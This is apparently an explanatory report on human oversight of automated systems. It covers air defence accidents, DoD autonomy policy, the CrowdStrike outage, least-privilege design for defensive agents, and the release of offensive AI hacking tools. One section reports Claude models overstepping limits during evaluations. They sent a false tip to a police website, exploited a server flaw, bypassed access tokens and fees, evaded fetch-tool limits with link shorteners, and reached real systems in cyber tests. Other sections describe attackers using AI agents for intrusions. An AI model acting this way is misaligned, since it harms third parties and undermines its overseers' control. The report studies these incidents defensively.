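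Boeing classified the hazard of a false MCAS activation using assumptions about how pilots would respond. A manufacturer that expects pilots to correct a fault can rate it as less dangerous and build fewer safeguards against it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that their actions "did not match the assumptions of pilot responses to unintended MCAS operation". Boeing's safety case relied on the pilots, but they did not know what Boeing expected them to do.

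Giving operators more authority would not have solved this by itself. Boeing aircraft traditionally let pilots carry out a manoeuvre that the computer warns against, whereas Airbus computers block commands that would take the aircraft beyond set limits. Kahn and colleagues find good safety records under both approaches, provided that the manufacturer applies its chosen approach consistently and tells pilots about any exceptions.

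### Crews, institutions and designers

Accounts of such accidents differ on the cause. Kahn and colleagues look at how an organisation trains and instructs its people to use a machine, comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has very similar semi-automatic and automatic modes.

The Army and the Navy use these modes differently. By 2002 the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the Army's training favoured rote drills over judgement. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify a contact and can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns crews that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty. If an aircraft does not answer, crews should send other aircraft to look at it, but if time is short they must assume it is an enemy.

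Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army biased its crews towards the machine and the Navy biased its crews towards human decisions. Their conclusion about the Army fits the Patriot fratricides of 2003. They report that in some of these, an operator had confirmed the computer's mistaken choice. The evidence about the Navy is weaker, because the manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shooting and may describe lessons from it rather than the training that crew received. USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis cruiser, shot down an American jet a month after the CSET study came out. We cannot tell which approach is safer without knowing how many aircraft each service's crews assessed correctly.

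Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, doubt that any training could make the operator's job manageable. They catalogued automatic features in 28 air defence systems and studied failures in four of them. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator has little to do most of the time, but then must judge within moments whether the computer's assessment of a situation is wrong. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces have come to treat this arrangement as normal without ever openly deciding that it should be.

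Bode and Watts want a treaty requiring that operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and can scrutinise the machine's decision before it takes effect. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. These conditions are a good description of what the Vincennes crew lacked. However, the study is limited as evidence that supervision rarely works, because Bode and Watts examined systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, and an operator who stops a bad shot seldom prompts an inquiry.

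Ding thinks the problems that cause accidents with these systems often begin years before a crew uses them. Two older theories dominate the study of such accidents. One holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little room to correct errors, and the other that well-run organisations can nearly always prevent them. Ding objects that both focus on what happens after a military starts using a system, and so neglect the contractors who write most of its software.

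Like Hawley, Ding blames the "waterfall" method of procurement, in which operators first try a system when it is too late to make basic changes. Jaffe recalls that the Navy responded to the Aegis software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. As a result, confusing displays and other known weaknesses remain in place, and some weaknesses go undiscovered. Ding cites research on military aviation accidents that found that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage. The official report on Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but does not mention RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

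Hindsight could have affected Jaffe's memories, but Ding also has better evidence. Between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shooting, government auditors held interviews about Aegis testing. They found that crews in the tests could work out roughly where and when a threat would come and what type it would be. Ding also describes the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but in a later review it criticised designers for adding automation without considering people who knew the older equipment.

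For comparison, Ding cites the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where the Air Force used planning software that its developers had improved through repeated contact with users. Ding argues that this reduced the risk of accidents. However, this is only one case, and planning flights is a different task from deciding whether to fire at an aircraft.

Researchers disagree about what to change. Kahn and colleagues would review an organisation's training and rules, Bode and Watts would restrict what the machine may decide, and Ding would involve operators in the design from the beginning. The 737 MAX case most clearly supports an explanation based on design, because crews at different airlines met the same fault and none responded as Boeing had assumed. It is weaker evidence about military procurement, since Boeing developed the aircraft commercially. The Patriot shootings support both Ding and Kahn's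 group, because designers left known weaknesses in the system and the Army then taught crews to trust it.

The Vincennes case is harder to assign to one explanation. The missing indicator supports Ding's, but an RCA engineer with combat experience did ask for it, so bringing operators into a project helps only if someone has to listen to them. Every Aegis ship had the same display, so the display alone can't explain why this ship fired on an airliner. The crew's inexperience and the fighting around them must also have contributed.

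### What American policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, and training that covers the limits of a system in realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request more input from the operator. Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts, and retest it if the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning.

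The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though people commonly misread it as a ban, even inside the Defense Department, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The word "appropriate" draws most of the criticism. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the update left key terms ambiguous and kept the option of waiving senior officials' reviews. A purchaser could call almost any arrangement appropriate, and a reviewer would have no number to check it against. The American government defended the term's flexibility in a 2018 paper, arguing that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the particular function. A ship's last-ditch gun and a drone that searches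 a town for people present different problems, so a single rule would probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

A deeper dispute concerns the difference between judgement and control. The directive calls for human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require a person to control each shot by hand (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A commander who turns on an automatic gun in open water, after checking that no friendly aircraft are near, may have met that standard even if nobody examines the target. Bode and Watts would not accept this as sufficient, because they regard control at the moment of a specific attack as decisive. American allies have not settled the matter either. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites a British policy that combines both ideas and refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate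 human involvement".

Iran Air 655 shows that either phrase may achieve little without the details. A rule that a human must approve every attack would have changed nothing, because people on Vincennes did decide to fire on that particular aircraft, after minutes of discussion. The directive's less well-known requirement for a display that operators can readily understand might have given RCA's managers a reason to add Jaffe's indicator.

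The text may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite. CSIS notes that the memorandum also requires a yearly review. No new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text is still the latest available. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that hurried changes could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. Gallego also worried that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an incident so that an allied country would restrict American forces' access to its bases.

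### When a missile leaves seconds

Waiting for human approval can also kill people. Thirty-seven sailors died on Stark while the ship's automatic gun was not yet ready to fire. The Army gave a similar reason for using Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles. In November 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The order covers permission to use the systems rather than approval of individual shots, but it reflects the same concern about the danger of inaction.

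A salvo makes the problem worse. Suppose a ship's radar detects four missiles, five seconds apart. The ship must fire at each one within 40 seconds of detecting it, and an operator needs 15 seconds to check and approve each shot. Counting from the first detection, the operator approves the first three shots at 15, 30 and 45 seconds, all in time, but approves the fourth at 60 seconds, five seconds after its deadline. A second operator would solve this, but not if the enemy doubled the salvo by sending two missiles at a time.

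This is a strong argument for letting the system fire without approval at some targets, in some places, for limited periods. People can still exercise judgement beforehand by deciding which speeds and flight paths count as a missile's, which areas to exclude and when to switch the automatic mode off. The argument is much weaker when operators have minutes to decide, as they did on Vincennes. A developer should therefore ask the customer how quickly each type of threat arrives, and should not choose the mode for all of them based on the fastest.

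### An intervention test

A reviewer can test whether operators are a working safeguard by giving them a system that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they stop it in time. The test should use ordinary crews rather than the contractor's best people, on the real displays, after several hours on shift and with the usual radio traffic. The reviewer plants errors that resemble past ones, such as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, a false missile track, or a track number that moves to another aircraft. Unlike the Aegis tests, where crews could guess the threats, this test must not let crews guess when an error is coming.

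For each planted error, the reviewer sets a deadline, the last moment when intervening would still prevent the harm. A correct decision after that counts as a failure. The reviewer also counts how often crews stop the machine when its decision is correct, because a crew that blocks every shot would otherwise get a perfect score.

Suppose 20 crews each handle 50 simulated engagements, and the machine is wrong in 40 of the 1,000.

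| Machine's decision | Crew's response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Stopped it in time | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Wrong | Stopped it too late | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Wrong | Let it continue | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Right | Let it continue | 912 of 960 | 95% |
| Right | Stopped it | 48 of 960 | 5% |

If the test had ignored timing, the crews would have scored 75% for catching errors. The useful figure is the 45% they caught in time. Because the test included only 40 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 60%.

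Whether these crews do more good than harm depends on how often the machine is wrong in actual use. Let *e* be the share of its decisions to fire that are wrong, *c* the share of those that crews stop in time, and *w* the share of right decisions that they block. If *H* is the harm from a wrong shot and *M* the harm from failing to fire at a real threat, the crew's power to intervene reduces the total harm when:

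$$e\,c\,H > (1-e)\,w\,M$$

The test results give a *c* of 0.45 and a *w* of 0.05. If 20% of the machine's decisions to fire are wrong, roughly Patriot's record in 2003, intervention is worthwhile if a wrong shot does at least 0.44 times as much harm as a missed threat. If only 1% are wrong, a wrong shot would have to do at least 11 times as much harm. The same crew can therefore be useful when many friendly aircraft are flying but do more harm than good during a missile attack, when fewer of the machine's decisions to fire are wrong.

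Crews will probably perform better in this test than in real operations, because they know they are being tested and they meet two errors in 50 engagements. A real crew may go months without seeing an error and come to trust the system more. Reviewers can reduce this effect by slipping a few simulated errors into routine training shifts over a long period, with the weapons disconnected.

Repeating the test with one change at a time helps show what the operators lack. If another 30 seconds raises the score sharply, they need more time, and the developer could have the system warn them earlier. If an indicator like Jaffe's raises it, the display was the problem. If crews with twice the training do much better, the customer has to pay for that training, and the developer should say so before the sale. If none of these changes helps, the developer should rate hazards as if nobody will intervene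 and restrict what the machine can do without approval.

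## Limiting what a defensive software agent can reach and change

Security software often acts when nobody is watching. A program that protects a company's computers may block a file on thousands of them overnight, and the staff find out when they read the log. Developers can't rely on an operator to catch a mistake in time, so they should limit how much damage one mistake can do.

### Why protective software gets deep access

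The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and all other programs. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), this lets Falcon detect when programs start and files change, and stop malware before it does anything. Falcon also loads early in startup, because some malware launches before ordinary programs do.

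CrowdStrike's Falcon software also has to change quickly. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so the company sends out new detection rules from its servers without altering the program itself.

Errors do more damage in the kernel than in an ordinary program. If an ordinary program tries to read memory that isn't there, Windows usually closes only that program, but if code in the kernel does so, the whole computer crashes. Sending an update to all customers at once also makes errors worse, because every customer receives any mistake in it.

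### The CrowdStrike outage

In February 2024, CrowdStrike gave Falcon a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The new type's definition listed 21 pieces of information that a rule could check, but the code supplied the rules with only 20.

Nobody noticed the missing item for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never checked that item. On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported an event of this kind, Falcon looked for the item, read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected about 8.5 million Windows machines.

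CrowdStrike had run several checks that could have caught this. Its 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard, and so did the stress test. A separate program validated the two new rules before release, but it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 items. The earlier rules had also worked on customers' computers, but neither they nor the checks had made Falcon read the 21st item.

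Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own computers (CrowdStrike, 2024). It also put each version through Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests used only the rules that existed at the time. CrowdStrike did not release later rules in stages, which it regarded as configuration data rather than code. A developer would do better to classify an update by what it can break.

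CrowdStrike withdrew the rules the same day, but some machines kept crashing before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these machines in Safe Mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and might first need a recovery key to unlock its encrypted disk. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference within the usual weekly variation.

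CrowdStrike's report of 6 August lists these changes, among others:

| Weakness | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared the number of items defined with the number supplied | Automatic check whenever CrowdStrike builds Falcon | In use from 27 July |
| Falcon could read past the end of the list | Falcon checks the length of the list first | Written 25 July, due to reach all customers by 9 August |
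| Tests used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests of every field without wildcards | Done by 6 August |
| The validating program assumed 21 items | Further checks in that program | Due by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike did not release rules in stages | Staged release, and customers can choose when and where to install rules | Done by 6 August |

CrowdStrike wrote that the same scenario is "now incapable of recurring". The claim is believable because the company supplied the missing item and stopped Falcon from reading past the end of the list. The new build check also found no other rule type with the wrong number of items.

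There is much less evidence that the staged release works. CrowdStrike published its report 18 days after the outage, when it could describe the new procedure but say little about its results. It also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code, but a code review can't show how well a company will respond to the first crash reports. The most useful evidence would be how many faulty rules CrowdStrike has since stopped at the first stage and how many machines each one reached. A long period without an outage would be weaker evidence, since several rules of the faulty type had worked well before July.

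### Claude on real websites

Developers can also give an agent too much access while they are testing it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages had a form for tips about murders, and Claude filled it in as if it might know something about the case.

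Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never gone to investigators. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that they complained the company had left them uninformed for months. In their statement, the police reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and said companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

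Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. Besides submitting forms, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic told each agency, briefed the White House and assessed the real-world impact as "minimal".

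That seems right for the Philadelphia tip, but partly because it ended up as spam. A more convincing tip might have taken up days of detectives' time. Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, and is changing its training to make this less likely. The tip looks like a different problem. Claude should never have submitted the form, but it seems to have met no restriction on doing so, so training it to respect restrictions might not have helped.

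According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also wants other layers of defence. It suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate.

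Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than four earlier ones, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Such tests are meant to reveal dangerous abilities before release, and testers usually switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse. In these four cases, the test environment was already online because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. Claude therefore did not have to break out of it, although early reports described models escaping from their test environments. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

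The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

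Attackers can also exploit an agent's access. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) showed that attackers can turn AI cyber-defence agents against their users.

### Least privilege and isolated tests

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task, and only for as long as it needs it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to find infected computers. The agent needs to read every computer's security log and disconnect computers from the network, but it doesn't need to edit patient records or create administrator accounts. The hospital can also split the job so that the part that reads logs can't disconnect computers itself and has to send requests to a simpler program that disconnects them. If an attacker tricks the part that reads logs, the simpler program can still reject the request.

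Limiting access is harder for a program like Falcon, which needs the kernel for some of its work. Developers could keep a small part in the kernel to observe and block activity, and interpret new rules outside it, where an error would probably crash one program instead of the computer. However, the part outside the kernel might be easier for malware to attack, and passing information between the two parts takes time. CrowdStrike moves functions out of the kernel as Windows makes this possible, but in 2024 it thought that significant work remained.

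The next measure is an isolated test environment, from which an agent cannot reach any real system. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not isolate it, and may be dangerous if the model then mistakes a real company's server for part of the exercise. The network has to block the connection. Before each run, a small program could try to reach an outside address and cancel the test if it connects. This check would probably have caught the mistake in the four Claude cases.

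Isolation makes tests less realistic, which is a drawback for an agent that will later work on the web. Developers can use saved copies of websites for most tests and allow live access only to sites whose owners have agreed. A copy of the police page would have shown just as clearly that Claude would submit the form.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer sends an update to a few machines, then waits and checks for problems before sending it to more. For a rough comparison, we can treat the 8.5 million machines in the CrowdStrike outage as all those that a faulty update would crash if everyone received it. We also assume that each stage is a random sample and that each repair takes half an hour of someone's time.

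| Share reached before detection | Machines crashed | Hours of repair work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85,000 | 42,500 |
| 10% | 850,000 | 425,000 |
| 100% | 8,500,000 | 4,250,000 |

Even the first row would be a serious incident, so the first stage should be much smaller than 1%. If an update crashes every machine, 100 of the developer's own computers are enough to reveal it. Rarer faults need more machines. If a fault crashes a share *q* of machines, the chance of seeing at least one crash among *n* of them is:

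$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If a fault crashes one machine in 10,000, a rollout stage of 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of including a crash. A stage of 85,000 would almost certainly include at least one, but the developer could easily overlook the expected eight or nine among ordinary crashes.

The waiting time also matters. Falcon crashed at the next relevant event, so a short wait would have exposed the fault. The clock error in the Patriot battery at Dhahran became disabling only after about 20 hours, so a one-hour trial would not have revealed it, however many batteries took part.

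The machines that receive an update first also need to resemble the rest. If hospitals and airlines all choose to install updates last, the early stages of a rollout may include none of their unusual equipment.

### Limits on actions, and reversible actions first

A staged release does not help much when an agent makes a bad decision by itself. Suppose the hospital's agent mistakes a common printer driver for malware and finds it on 4,000 computers. It could disconnect them all within minutes, but a limit of 20 an hour would make it stop after 20 and ask a person.

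An attacker might trigger 20 false alarms to use up the allowance, so the agent should alert someone when it reaches the limit, and staff should be able to raise the limit quickly during a real outbreak. Limits on the kind of action are harder to exploit this way. For example, the agent might need approval to disconnect any computer in intensive care, even if it has taken no other action that day. A web agent might be allowed to read any page but need approval to submit a form.

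When several actions would contain a threat, the agent should start with one that people can undo. It can move a suspicious file to a locked folder instead of deleting it, or suspend an account instead of erasing it. A person can then decide later whether to take the permanent step. Nobody can reliably take back a tip to the police, an e-mail or a payment, so these need approval beforehand. Some actions can cause lasting harm even if they are quickly reversed. Staff can reconnect a patient monitor in ten seconds, but the patient may have needed help while it was off.

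### Logs and a tested way back

After a mistake, people need a record of what the agent did, what it saw and which version was running. Anthropic kept such records but had difficulty finding the incidents in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three of the four serious incidents. The fourth took place in January but was found only in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

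Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring, but the search couldn't undo an intrusion from seven months earlier.

Anthropic has since added a faster check. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape from a test environment or probe it aggressively. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably have helped in the four serious cases, but it might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because Claude was supposed to be on the web in that case.

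A rollback returns a system to an earlier working version. Developers have to test it on machines that are already broken, as CrowdStrike's experience shows. The company could withdraw its rules in the ordinary way, but a computer that crashes during start-up may never receive the correction. A computer that has crashed twice in a row could instead load the previous rules by itself, without a network connection. The developer can test this by installing a bad rule on some spare machines and checking that they recover without human help. Customers should also check that they can access their disk recovery keys when the server that stores them has crashed too.

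### What slower protection costs

All these measures can delay a defence, leaving machines exposed. Suppose a developer sends a new rule to 1% of 8.5 million machines immediately, to 10% after an hour and to all of them after four hours. The average delay is about 3.7 hours, so the machines spend a combined total of roughly 31 million hours without the new protection.

Whether releasing updates in stages is worthwhile depends on how often updates are faulty and how fast the attack is spreading. Suppose one update in 10,000 would crash every machine that receives it. Sending updates to everyone at once then causes an average of 850 crashes per update. If the developer always catches the fault at the 1% stage, the average falls to 8.5, so the stages prevent about 840 crashes per update. If an infected machine is as bad as a crashed one, the delay does more harm than good only when the attack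 infects more than about 27 of every million unprotected machines each hour. If an infection is ten times as bad as a crash, that threshold falls to about 2.7 per million.

These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that the speed of a rule's release should depend on the threat. A rule against a rarely used attack method can wait four hours, but a rule against a fast-spreading worm probably should not. Even in an emergency, the developer could first test the rule on its own computers for ten minutes, which would very likely have revealed the fault of 19 July.

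## Choosing how to release a security tool that can also attack

Some defensive software breaks into computers on purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether criminals could reach its patient records can commission a penetration test, an authorised attack on its own network. The hospital would learn less from a list of known flaws, because intruders often combine several small weaknesses, each of which staff would have put off fixing. A test also shows whether anyone notices the intrusion and how long they take to respond.

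Criminals can easily adopt security testing tools, because a test and a crime can consist of the same actions. The difference is the owner's permission, which software can't reliably check. Anyone can also copy a program in seconds, whereas a stolen missile battery needs spare parts and a trained crew. Developers can't remove the harmful function without removing the useful one, so they can influence misuse mainly through how they release the tool.

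### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, which the programmer Raphael Mudge released in 2012, imitates an intruder already inside a network so that security teams can practise finding one. Its present owner, Fortra, vets buyers before selling them a licence. Criminals still got it, mostly by sharing copies with the licence check removed. In 2023 Microsoft linked such copies to ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and counted more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations by the ransomware families involved.

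Fortra then tried to stop the use of unauthorised copies of its product. In March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and a healthcare security group to act against servers running these copies. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency gave internet companies a list of 690 addresses, and the companies took 593 of them offline within a week. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

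The 80% figure comes from Fortra, the vendor, which did not give the counts behind it. It covers only copies that investigators could see. Some criminals also switched to rival tools such as Sliver, which is free, so break-ins may have fallen by much less than 80%. The campaign probably did make Cobalt Strike harder to abuse, but few developers could repeat it. Fortra had a copyright to enforce, Microsoft as a partner and the help of several police forces. A developer who has given everyone permission to copy a tool can't use copyright to stop them from copying it.

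### AI tools that do most of the work

In the newer tools, the user connects a language model and names a target, and AI agents carry out much of the test themselves. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the American government's cyber-defence agency, lists five that the agency has seen attackers use: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI. CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had hit, as Greig reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

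Earlier warnings were based on much less evidence. In September 2025 the security company Check Point warned that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use HexStrike AI, a free tool for security testers, against newly announced flaws in Citrix equipment. Its evidence was the forum posts, whose writers may have exaggerated. CISA has since said that it has seen attackers use the tool, which is stronger evidence, although it gave no victims or dates.

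The evidence about Villager, a Chinese tool, is weaker still. In the same month another security company, Straiker, reported almost 11,000 downloads in two months and warned that attackers could adopt Villager as they had Cobalt Strike. Download counts also include those by researchers, students and websites that copy everything automatically. Straiker did not identify a victim, and CISA's list does not include the tool.

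Cairn is an open-source platform on which groups of AI agents work through a problem. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen copies that hackers had accidentally left visible on the web, and could watch them at work. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes the busiest of these hackers, a Chinese speaker who used agents to attack online shops in four countries. Between 25 September and mid-October, the agents targeted more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies. Fagerland estimated the total AI bill at roughly 5,000 dollars.

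The success rate was therefore about 8%, and each attempt on a site cost about 4 dollars. The 50 dollars per breach that Fagerland reported includes the failed attempts but not the hacker's time or any servers. If better defences had halved the success rate, each breach would have cost 100 dollars, which would hardly deter anyone who can resell customer data.

These breaches are better documented than most because Reuters independently reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity and identified the victims, though it could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack had reached only a separate site with product support pages. Two smaller businesses confirmed breaches, and the engine maker Cummins was still investigating. The "over 100 breached" may include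 many sites with little worth stealing.

Google's assessments changed quickly over the same months. According to its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), its analysts thought in September that the most advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. By the time that report came out on 30 October, they were giving advice on highly automated intrusions that had already happened. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, said such activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Google attributed the first fully automated cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers using a system called exploit_agent, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

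That attack may not have been the first fully automated one, depending on how the term is defined, because Fagerland had already described agents completing intrusions without human help. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) extended the bureau's warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. The bureau uses "super intelligence" to mean the AI agents in these tools. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

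### Withdrawing a tool after release

The developer of ARTEX, known as Autumn-27, tried to withdraw the tool less than three months after releasing it. Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026 on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that its licence was AGPL-3.0, which lets anyone run and copy a program for any purpose. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). On 8 October Autumn-27 withdrew the code, writing that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing.

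Nine days later, a hacking group linked to China began using ARTEX to spy on foreign ministries, telecoms companies and others, as Jones reports in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (2026). CrowdStrike tracked the campaign and counted more than 200 targets in 14 countries. Far fewer suffered a serious intrusion, and the group installed a backdoor at about nine.

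ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages that were visible on the internet at some point between June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. That is about 160 new pages a day, up from about 11 a day between release and withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers, whom the news coverage must have attracted too, so the count doesn't measure how much crime there was. But it shows that the withdrawal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading.

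Other people had kept the code and continued developing it. YAC News lists an English translation and 11 families of modified versions, and the FBI mentions a paid edition. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) reports that several people still offering the tool for download spoke to the news site 404 Media. Someone also hid a backdoor in one ready-made package, which gave outsiders control of any computer running it. Users downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and some of them may have been honest testers who could no longer get ARTEX from its author.

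The Chinese security company ThreatBook had the same difficulty with CyberStrikeAI, which it had bought only in September. In November 2026 it ended the open-source version after attackers abused it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that GitHub users had by then made more than 1,300 forks, or full copies, and that some independent copies stayed online. ThreatBook warned users that those copies might not be safe. The original had carried a notice telling people to test only systems they owned or had permission to attack, but attackers could ignore it.

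Withdrawing a tool still has some value, since it ends the author's own improvements and may deter casual users. It works best early, because a week after release there may be only a few dozen copies. Autumn-27 waited more than ten weeks to withdraw ARTEX, and attackers had been using it for much of that time.

### Ways to release

A developer has several alternatives to publishing everything at once. They differ in whom they help and in how much the developer can change later.

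| Form of release | Who gains | Who loses out | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full open release | Everyone who can run the tool, including criminals | Organisations that attackers reach before they can repair their flaws | No |
| Delayed release | Defenders with early access, then everyone | Defenders outside the early group, until the date | Only before the date |
| Licensed sale | Customers who can pay and pass a check | Small organisations and independent researchers | Partly, by ending licences and updates |
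| Vetted access to an online service | Approved users | People who can't prove their identity or purpose | Yes, by closing accounts, though not for harm already done |
| Removing attack material from an AI model's training | People who want a capable general model | Testers who need the missing skills | The developer can train another version, but can't recall published weights |

OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing it in stages from February to November and watching for misuse in between. For a security tool, the delay has to be long enough for people to fix the flaws it finds. Suppose a tool reveals a flaw in a widely used program, and half of the organisations that still have the flaw fix it each month. A one-month delay leaves 50% of them exposed on the release date, and a three-month delay leaves 12.5%. A six-month delay would leave under 2%,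 but defenders without early access would have to wait six months for the tool. A delay also does nothing about flaws that nobody with early access looks for.

Developers can give vetted access to few users or many. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February and let individuals apply by verifying their identity. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams.

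The wider programme reaches more small defenders, but one misused account is enough to cause harm. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance per year of turning malicious or having their login stolen. With 50 users, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 5%. With 5,000 users, it is over 99%. A company that runs a large programme therefore has to expect some abuse and look for it on its own service. It could also require users to prove that they control the target, for instance by putting a given code on the website they want to test, because an identity check alone would not stop a real security consultant from attacking a stranger.

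The FBI's findings suggest a limit to what any one company's vetting can achieve. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, and users can connect it to Claude, GPT or many others. In the attackers' copies that analysts examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that had no noticeable tendency to refuse when the user called the work penetration testing. Restricting a model therefore helps most while it is much better at hacking than the models available to everyone.

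The Chinese company Moonshot tried to leave hacking skill out of the model itself. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have shown. Much of the skill probably comes from general ability in programming and problem-solving, which Moonshot can't remove without ruining the product.

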